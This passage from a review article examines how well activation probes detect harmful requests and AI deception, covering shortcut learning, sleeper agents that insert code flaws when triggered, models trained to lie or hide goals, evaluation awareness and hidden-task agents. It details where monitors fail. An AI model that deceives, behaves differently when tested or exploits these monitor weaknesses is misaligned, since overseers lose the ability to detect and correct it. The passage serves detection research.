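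A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary word tags. The difference of 26.0 points is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This favors linear probes, but 71% is still high, because a probe that can memorize arbitrary tags for thousands of words can also act as a keyword list.

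The control needs adapting for misuse probes, which label whole requests. Requests rarely repeat, so if an auditor randomizes each label separately, the probe will do no better than guessing on new requests, and the auditor will learn little. The auditor will learn more by using labels that still follow a suspected shortcut but are unrelated to harm.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a control of this kind. Activations copied from early in the model's reasoning helped it answer correctly more often than later ones did, so a probe meant to predict this help could score well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so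 the real probes had detected more than position.

To test a misuse probe, an auditor could shuffle the labels among requests that share an opening phrase. If the probe did as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, the phrase would explain its performance. But if every request that begins "How to" is harmful, shuffling changes no labels, and the auditor needs new examples.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the original control tasks because their random tags don't resemble natural language, and the best model for them is one that only memorizes. A selective probe has therefore passed a test of memorization, but it may still have learned the wrong property.

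### Keeping the phrasing and removing the harm

Wang and colleagues took four collections of malicious requests and had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then ran the edited requests through probes on three of the models. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these now harmless requests.

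Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase the edited requests from two of the collections. The probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of these as harmless, which they attribute to the loss of phrasing typical of malicious requests. But these probes may treat most unfamiliar text as harmless, as the ones trained on BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions did with real attacks from HarmBench. To rule this out, a tester would also have to rephrase the original harmful requests in the same way and check that the probes still flag them.

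Some of the edits were also unnatural. The instructions to GPT-4o specified similar-sounding words and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A model might well treat that as a misspelled request about money laundering. Pairs of natural requests, such as one for a phishing email to use in an attack and one for a phishing email to use in a training course, would be a fairer test but take more work to write.

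### Harmless requests with alarming words

Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are natural requests that contain alarming words.

Training on XSTest itself reduces this problem but does not remove it. Tsatsos's probes trained this way flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. At the same threshold, they caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. The probes could therefore distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful to some extent, but a company that blocked every flagged prompt would still block about a third of those harmless ones.

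### Leaving out whole datasets

The last test covers shortcuts that nobody has thought of. The auditor trains the probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used this test on 18 datasets containing 105,000 examples of attacks and ordinary text. The attacks included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email.

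A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with the usual random split, but 0.912 when tested on whole datasets left out of training. The AUROC of probes on three other models fell by between 0.08 and 0.165. Results varied widely around these averages across datasets and models. With its default threshold, the Llama probe caught 99% of one set of injection attacks, while the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

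A probe can do well on a random split by recognizing where a text came from. Many of the datasets contained only malicious texts or only harmless ones, so knowing a text's source was often enough to know its label. A classifier trained to identify the source of a text from its activation was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Fomin also looked for the responsible features by fitting probes on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For each latent j, Fomin calculated

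$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where w_j is the latent's weight in the full probe and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. If r_j is near 1, the weight does not depend on any single dataset. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights in Llama, 14 had values below 0.5. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing.

Setting those 14 latents to zero barely changed performance on the left-out datasets, because other latents compensated. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose a lot on one dataset and fell a lot on another, so information about the source seems to overlap with information about attacks. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause it. Some of the gap may reflect attacks that differ from anything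 in training.

Testing on a dataset left out of training can still be too easy if a similar one remains. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests. Average accuracy on the two was 71% when only the tested one was left out, and 45% when both were. The test also can't reveal a weakness that none of the datasets covers, such as the Gemini linear probe's failure on very long inputs.

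### Whether the model has a usable feature for harm

Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that their probes learned superficial patterns that predicted the labels in the training data. This is narrower than their conclusion that learning such patterns is inherent to probing, because the model could still represent harm along a direction that fitting a probe to those data would not favor.

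One of their own experiments suggests this. They asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, and the models classified 96.5% to 100% of the requests in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. A model's choice between two one-word answers depends on a weighted sum of its last activation, so some direction must separate these requests by the time the model has read the question. But these four collections are easy to classify, and asking the models about the edited requests and XSTest would have been a stronger test.

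Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give more direct evidence. They studied three open chat models at two positions, the last token of the user's request and, some formatting tokens later, the last token before the reply. At the end of the request, activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly refused or accepted it. Just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

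The researchers then appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. When they added the harmfulness direction (a difference of means) to the activations of harmless requests, the answer tended to change from no to yes. When they added the refusal direction, the answer usually stayed no. This shows that the models use the harmfulness direction when judging requests. However, a model that judged requests partly by alarming words could behave the same way.

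They also built a detector from the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It correctly classified 79% to 100% of the safe XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused. It caught only 42% to 75% of the jailbreaks that used persuasion, so a direction can be useful and still miss many harmful prompts.

The best evidence that the training data are at fault comes from an experiment that changed only those data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text length were enough to pass the usual test for injection probes without any activations, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

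The researchers then added matched harmless examples to the training data. Some were the same conversations with the injection removed, and others were harmless texts formatted like an injection. Across six open models, the false alarm rate fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on the injection-free conversations and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the look-alikes. The probes still caught most attacks. The activations must therefore already have contained the information needed to avoid these false alarms. In applications the training data did not cover, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and how the researchers set the threshold.

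### Asking the model to classify the request

A suffix probe adds a question to the request and so uses the model's own ability to judge that request. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) investigated which part of the added text causes the improvement. Both work for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the field, but many of their findings are unfavorable to probes.

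They used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain attacks, and left out one dataset at a time. The models came from three families. After each request they added a short text, for example an instruction to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and fitted a linear probe at its last token. The system then discards the added text, so the user's answer stays the same. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, compared with no added text:

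| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification improved the ranking by up to about 4 points, and the meaningless labels A and B worked as well as the real ones. Qwen's probe improved little, probably because it was already good. Probes that combine many tokens also improved.

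On Gemma, the added text seems to make the directions for different attack datasets more similar. Their average cosine was 0.18 without it, nearly at right angles, and 0.90 with a classification request. With the request, when one dataset was left out, a difference of means calculated from the others separated its attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74.

It is still unclear why meaningless labels help. Asking the model to classify a request may make every property of the request easier to detect, or safety training may cause the model to process the question as one about harm. David and Fomin suggest repeating the experiment with a property unrelated to safety. They do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

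An auditor cannot determine what the probe detects by reading the added text, because that still depends on the examples used to fit the probe. The probe would rank requests about equally well if the text asked for "A or B" instead of "malicious or benign".

The real labels did matter at strict thresholds. At a 1% false positive rate on Llama, the average share of attacks caught rose from 31% without a suffix to 51% with the real labels, but fell to 22% with A and B. David and Fomin caution that measurements at a single strict threshold are noisy.

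### Deep text classifiers on the same tests

Deep text classifiers also fail many of these tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested Qwen3Guard-8B, a language model trained to detect unsafe text. The model was right on 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% of 145 new ones. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), the F1 score of a text classifier for prompt injection fell from 0.72 to 0.004 on jailbreaks from a new source. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The failure isn't universal, since another model, Granite Guardian, scored 0.90 on the same new source.

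Individual words and formats can mislead deep networks too. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), text classifiers received XSTest prompts a tenth at a time, and their danger scores often jumped when an alarming fragment appeared. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injections. When they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, one defended version of Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The same model without the defense refused at most 4% in either position. In the defended model's training data, attacks tended to come late in the prompt.

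Fomin compared a probe on Llama 3.1 8B directly with two of Meta's text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. In each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the text classifier's false positive rate on harmless datasets. The figures are the percentage of attacks caught:

| Attack type | Llama Guard 3 (3.0% false positives) | Probe at 3.0% | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4% false positives) | Probe at 0.4% |
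|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97 | 64 | 37 | 46 |
| Jailbreaks | 29 | 56 | 49 | 20 |
| Injections in emails and documents | 27 | 60 | 37 | 21 |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 15 | 54 | 100 | 12 |

Neither kind of detector is better overall. Llama Guard was trained to catch plain harmful requests, and it does much better than the probe on those but worse on everything else. At the stricter setting, the probe does worse than Prompt Guard on three of the four types.

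The comparison also isn't quite fair to either side. Fomin used the text classifiers as released, and their makers may not have trained them for all four attack types. But their training data may have included some of these public datasets, while the probe's training data never included the dataset used to test it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which measures the overlap between training and test data for text-based injection detectors, treats such overlap as a known weakness of published results.

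A fair comparison would retrain a deep classifier on the same examples as the probe, leaving out one dataset at a time. Kale and Vishwanath took a step toward this by giving their matched examples to a text-only filter, which also improved. Much the same remedy for shortcuts may therefore work for both kinds of detector.

The remedy is much easier to test on a probe, however, because refitting a logistic regression without one dataset takes minutes, while fine-tuning a deep classifier 18 times could take too much compute to be practical. An auditor can therefore search for a probe's shortcuts far more thoroughly, though the evidence so far doesn't show that probes are less prone to shortcuts than deep classifiers.

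## Testing whether a deception probe detects deception

A person can label a request as harmful or harmless by reading it, but can't label a statement as deceptive from its text alone. If a model gives 1987 as the opening year of a company that opened in 1978, the statement is a lie if the model knew the right year and a mistake if it didn't. Deception in the stricter sense also requires an aim, such as getting someone to believe the wrong year. A tester therefore needs evidence of what the model knows and intends before testing whether a probe detects deception.

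### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic avoided this problem by studying models it had trained to misbehave. These "sleeper agents" included a model equivalent to Claude 2 that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers therefore knew in advance which prompts would trigger the sabotage.

They built a probe without using that knowledge. They followed the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" in one text and "yes" in another, recorded the middle-layer activation at the end of each, and subtracted the second from the first. Trained on only these two examples, the probe separated prompts that would trigger sabotage from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written any code. In a forum discussion of the results, researchers from Anthropic reported that when they asked the model directly,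 its relative probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" predicted sabotage no better than chance.

As expected, the same method found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper training. But other checks cast doubt on whether the probe had found a direction specifically for danger or deception. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and probes built from question pairs unrelated to danger, each with one plainly false answer, reached up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, activations for coding prompts that triggered sabotage differed so much from those for other coding prompts that the trigger was sometimes the largest source of variation. Many directions will pick up a difference that large. The researchers suspected that how they trained the sabotage might have caused this difference, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would be as easy to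 detect.

### What counts as deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a sleeper agent may not be deceiving anyone. It could be carrying out a reflex triggered by the year 2024, much as an opossum plays dead without any belief about what the predator thinks. A detector that works on such reflexes may therefore not detect strategic deception.

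One way to distinguish strategic deception from a learned habit is to change what the listener seems to believe, which should matter only to a strategic deceiver. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps doing this when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A tester can vary what a language model's prompt implies about the listener's beliefs and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

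Many test sets have two other problems. Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a deceitful character to play, and it is unclear whether a model playing a part intends to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be honest in that context.

Some researchers avoid the question of intent by trying to detect lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. They still need evidence of what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked for such evidence in seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little. A model that has learned to say the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just be repeating it without believing it.

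Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then trained 13 models and used the models' written reasoning to check their beliefs. One held a hidden belief that the user was a woman. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine forms. When a user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and then denied it. Memorizing the denial alone would not explain why it chose the feminine forms.

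The detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.) The medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on lies that models were trained to tell. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs appeared in that reasoning.

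Some selection of this kind is hard to avoid, because the best-labelled tests use lies where researchers have shown that the model believes the opposite of what it says. These tests therefore cover only lies that another method can detect.

A probe that detects general misbehavior can still help an auditor decide where to look. But a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal, with 95% confidence" needs far better evidence, and Cooney and colleagues consider it well out of reach for current detectors.

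When a detector is simple and its code is public, other researchers can check and correct its reported results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues reran the probe and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

### Perfect aliasing

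Even when every label is correct, the training data may not determine what a probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting one letter.

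| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a builder wants a truth detector but has only examples of honest behavior, so they fit a probe on the ally trials with the secret bit as the label. In those trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so fitting a probe for the truth is the same calculation on the same data as fitting one for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

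An auditor can prove that the fitted weights are the unique best ones for the training examples, but the proof holds whether the builder names the probe "truth" or "prescribed answer", so it can't establish which of the two the probe detects.

The two names make opposite predictions on rival trials. Imagine four such trials. The two with a secret bit of 1 get probe scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and the two with a secret bit of 0 get 0.3 and 0.7. Only one of the four possible pairs is in the right order for a truth detector (0.4 is above 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25. For a detector of the prescribed answer, all the labels flip. The other three pairs are now in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. Flipping the labels reverses every pair, so for any set of scores

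$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

An AUROC near zero means that the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly but in reverse, so its scores are still informative.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it answered falsely on every rival trial. Probes fitted on ally trials to predict the secret bit from final-layer activations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, over three training runs. Linear probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the same label, scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The low AUROC is therefore not enough to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

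Reversing the sign of the first kind of probe doesn't produce the second, because it would correct the rival trials but make the ally trials wrong. A weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role doesn't work either. The secret bit is 1 when the prescribed answer is 1 to an ally or 0 to a rival, and no such sum can separate these two cases from the other two.

Perfect aliasing in the fitting data leaves it unclear which variable a probe tracks, but the probe may still track the truth. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. Their probes, fitted on ally data, scored 0.815 and 0.969 as truth detectors, so they mostly tracked the truth.

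Jayabahu acknowledges most of the experiment's limits. The mixed training set was about twice as large as the ally set and included labelled rival trials, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. All the main results come from one game with one-letter answers.

The most important limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt that the model has carried forward rather than a belief. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived reliably in that version.

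The results also don't show that the model uses the direction. Pushing the deceptive Gemma model's activations along that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Fitting a mixed probe also requires labelled examples of deception, and the owner of a model that has never been caught lying may not have any.

### Frozen and refitted probes

To compare a model's behavior under different prompts, a tester can fit a new probe for each prompt or use one probe throughout. Jayabahu compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. One version served as the reference. On the other 14, probes refitted on each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. The probe fitted only once, on the reference version, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000.

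On one version of the instruction, the refitted probe and the frozen probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same set of rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The model and activations were the same, so the difference came entirely from the probes' weights. Testing on additional honest examples might not have revealed it.

Refitting a probe can thus make it look as if a prompt has changed how the model represents the truth. But a frozen probe can miss information that a refitted one finds. When Jayabahu applied probes fitted on the game with a stated bit to the version where the model had to work out the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results.

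### Truth and obedience

Probes that researchers have proposed for real use seem to have a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a range of earlier linear probes and tested whether the probes ranked true answers above false ones.

One test checks whether a probe detects truth or compliance with instructions. The prompt is to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One response gives the true answer, 13, in round brackets, and the other gives a false answer, 11, in square brackets. The probe should rate the first response as more truthful if it detects truth, and the second if it detects compliance.

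Another test uses 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In its easier form, each false answer follows a prompt that sets up the character, and each true answer follows an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by telling the prompts apart. In the harder form, both answers follow the character prompt. The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

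| Training examples | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no pair from the sleeper-agent study | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

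The question pair that worked well on sleeper agents was close to chance even in the easier test. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the obedience test, and the exception ranked every answer backwards on another test. This is probably because models are trained to be honest, so in ordinary examples a true answer is also a compliant one.

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions that the model has to answer wrongly to follow its instructions, so an obedient answer is not always a true one. The probe is still a logistic regression on one token at one layer, and only the training data are more complex. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the data to separate truth from obedience. The result with the same character prompt is better evidence, because no such characters appeared in training.

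Researchers can remove only the confounders they think of, and others probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

### Naming a direction after a concept

Related research looks for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well only during tests. Researchers usually take the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that look like ordinary use. They then measure how well this direction separates other evaluation prompts from real-use prompts, and compare the scores across models.

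Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the wording matters. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting real use to make 36 pairs, and used the same tasks with every pair. Noël then scored the resulting directions on four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and calculated the scores' correlation with the logarithm of model size.

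Three of the pairs used the same words to announce the evaluation and differed only in how they suggested real use, but their correlations with model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Depending on that one choice of wording, a researcher could have reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size, has no relation to it, or shrinks. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for each pair was largely the same when Noël used different halves of the scoring prompts. Both positive and negative trends also appeared in two other model families.

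The directions themselves depended on the wording too. Two directions from the same pair of framings, calculated on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, which is an angle of about 68 degrees. One way to picture this is to write the direction for evaluation wording i and real-use wording j as

$$d_{ij} = c + e_i + r_j$$

where c is common to all the wordings, e_i comes from the way the prompt announces the evaluation and r_j from the way it suggests real use. In Noël's data, the common part accounted for 27.3% of the variance in the directions, the evaluation wording for 39.9% and the real-use wording for 31.5%.

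Calling d the "evaluation-awareness direction" implies that c makes up most of it. The cosine of 0.9995 shows only that the builder has measured the effect of one wording precisely, because averaging over more tasks removes differences between tasks but not e_i or r_j. So far, the builder has shown only that d is the difference between two particular prompts in one model. To support the name, the builder has to vary the wording and measure how much of the direction remains.

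Comparisons between models are even less reliable. The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. Different wordings ranked the models differently, so adding scoring prompts would barely help. On a scale where 1 means the measured differences between models are fully reliable, a single pair of wordings scored 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise this to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

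The scoring prompts also have a shortcut, since a word-count classifier separated the test prompts from the real ones with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël shuffled the labels that defined a published direction, the resulting directions still averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores for four Qwen models.

The variance figures come from only four models, and the reliability score for a single pair of wordings ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across three model families. Noël finds that this way of measuring whether models can recognize an evaluation mostly measures the prompt, and makes no claim about whether they can.

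A deception probe's performance can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions used to train it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B using pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of training statements.

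### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues treat this dependence as useful for building probes. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing and concealment. Within each pair, the model's reply was the same true statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The probe ignored the last five tokens, so it had to rely on the instruction's effect on the model's activations.

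On ten test sets, a probe with general instructions to be honest or deceptive had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialized probes for each test set raised it to 0.797.

The last figure is too optimistic, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results. When they picked the best probe on one half of a test set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe was among the top three on 8 of these sets, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat the general probe on 12. Matching the probe to the kind of deception therefore helps, but less than the best-case figure suggests.

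In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. The general probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe for outright lies correctly did not. The researchers suggest that the general probe may classify telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it has the same flaw as the ally-fitted probe in Jayabahu's game.

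Each specialized probe is as simple as the general one, but the user has to know which kind of deception to expect. Running all of them avoids this but produces more false alarms. If 16 probes each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, about 15% of honest answers would trigger at least one probe. The real figure would probably be lower, since several of the probes give very similar scores.

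The main difficulty seems to be finding the right direction without examples from the test set, not the use of a linear formula. Linear probes trained on examples from each of the ten test sets reached AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them.

### Keeping the parts that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a way to find that direction. They trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama 3.1 8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task).

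They then split the training activations into principal components and kept the 100 with the most variance. They used labelled examples from the new tests to search for the components that worked best on those tests. Probes that used only 8 to 15 components, with weights still fitted to the role-play data, reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play data therefore contained enough information to fit a much better probe, but the original probe also used components that did not transfer.

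That search needs labels from the new test, which a builder usually lacks. So Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described how the two groups differed and rated how likely that difference was to hold in other settings. A probe on the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, which closed 78% and 25% of the gaps to the probes built with the search.

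The gain costs nothing when the probe runs. If p_k is the direction of component k and v_k is its weight, the score is

$$s = b + \sum_k v_k\,(p_k \cdot h) = b + \Big(\sum_k v_k\, p_k\Big) \cdot h$$

which is an ordinary linear probe with a single weight vector. An auditor also gets 19 terms with written descriptions. But the choice of components now depends on the judgment of a language model, and nobody has tested causally whether the descriptions are right. The formula is as simple as before, while the process that produced it has become harder to check. The results also cover only one model and one training set.

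### More data and larger probes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, collects 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. In nearly all cases, the conversation or common knowledge establishes the truth, so the label does not depend on which model reads the conversation.

Many examples end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" After an honest answer, "Yes" is true and "No" is a lie, and after a deceptive answer the reverse holds. The dataset contains all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "No" or an earlier lie. Like Jayabahu's mixed training set, this design separates labels that would otherwise coincide.

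Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. One test used SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent carries out an ordinary task and, in some runs, also has instructions to pursue a hidden one. The last column gives the AUROC for detecting steps towards the hidden task when the agent was Kimi K3, a large open model:

| Probe | Calculation | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
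| Linear ensemble | A weighted sum at one token for each layer, then an average over layers | 0.89 |
| Small network ensemble | A two-layer network in place of each weighted sum | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | A score based on averages over tokens and on how compressed activations vary together | 0.98 |
| Axial probe | A small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers | 0.98 |

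Of the four designs, only the linear ensemble is still a weighted sum of activations. But on the larger Qwen and Nemotron models, all four were within 0.05 of each other, so choosing a linear probe would sacrifice little performance there. The probes kept improving as training data was added, up to the full dataset, and more data does not complicate the formula. The larger, more complex designs clearly performed better only on Kimi K3 and in one other test, on answers that a hint had changed.

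The best probes slightly outperformed language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On SHADE-Arena, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe's detection rate for steps after the agent had begun its hidden task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a Kimi K3 monitor's. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, so performance on new data could differ.

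The probes also had an advantage over the text monitors, which did not see the agent's system prompt. That prompt contained the hidden instructions, which can affect the agent's activations. Detecting the instructions alone would not produce a perfect score, because steps before the agent started on the hidden task counted as negatives, but it could still help a probe recognize runs that had no hidden task.

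A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsified claims by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The agents in this test were Google's Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore worked as a text classifier, with no access to Gemini's internal state. Its AUROC shows that a detector can rank deceptive transcripts well without such access.

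Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight models trained to have hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The models denied having particular goals, and the same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so a probe could not identify the lies from the wording alone. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last.

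On this test, a much simpler score did just as well on average as the axial probe, which is a small transformer. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. The score had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. The score is itself a linear probe, but the researchers did not have to fit its weights.

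The labelling problem also arises with one of the eight models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied the goal to business customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users.

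The researchers suggest that, with free users, the model takes on a persona that does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag the denials. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal in any context would count the unflagged denials as misses. The probe's measured accuracy therefore depends on which definition of belief the auditor adopts, even though its scores stay the same.

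## Writing readable rules over probe outputs

The misuse and deception probes described so far are hard to test largely because each has to detect one broad property. Another design is to train detectors for many smaller concepts with plain names, such as "threaten" or "taxation", and have a person write the policy as a logical rule over those names. A rule for tax scams, for example, could flag conversations that contain both a threat and taxation. This design is meant to keep the rules as readable as hand-written keyword rules while using detectors that respond to meaning instead of keywords.

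Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues built a system of this kind, published it as *GAVEL* in January 2026 and released the code. They took the idea from cybersecurity, where defenders share detection rules. Snort rules describe suspicious network traffic and YARA rules describe patterns in malicious files, so one team can write a rule for a new attack and others can read, edit and run it. Researchers took GAVEL to the security conference Black Hat USA in 2026, aiming to start a similar open collection of rules for AI. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* described GAVEL that July as still a research project.

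### From example texts to rules

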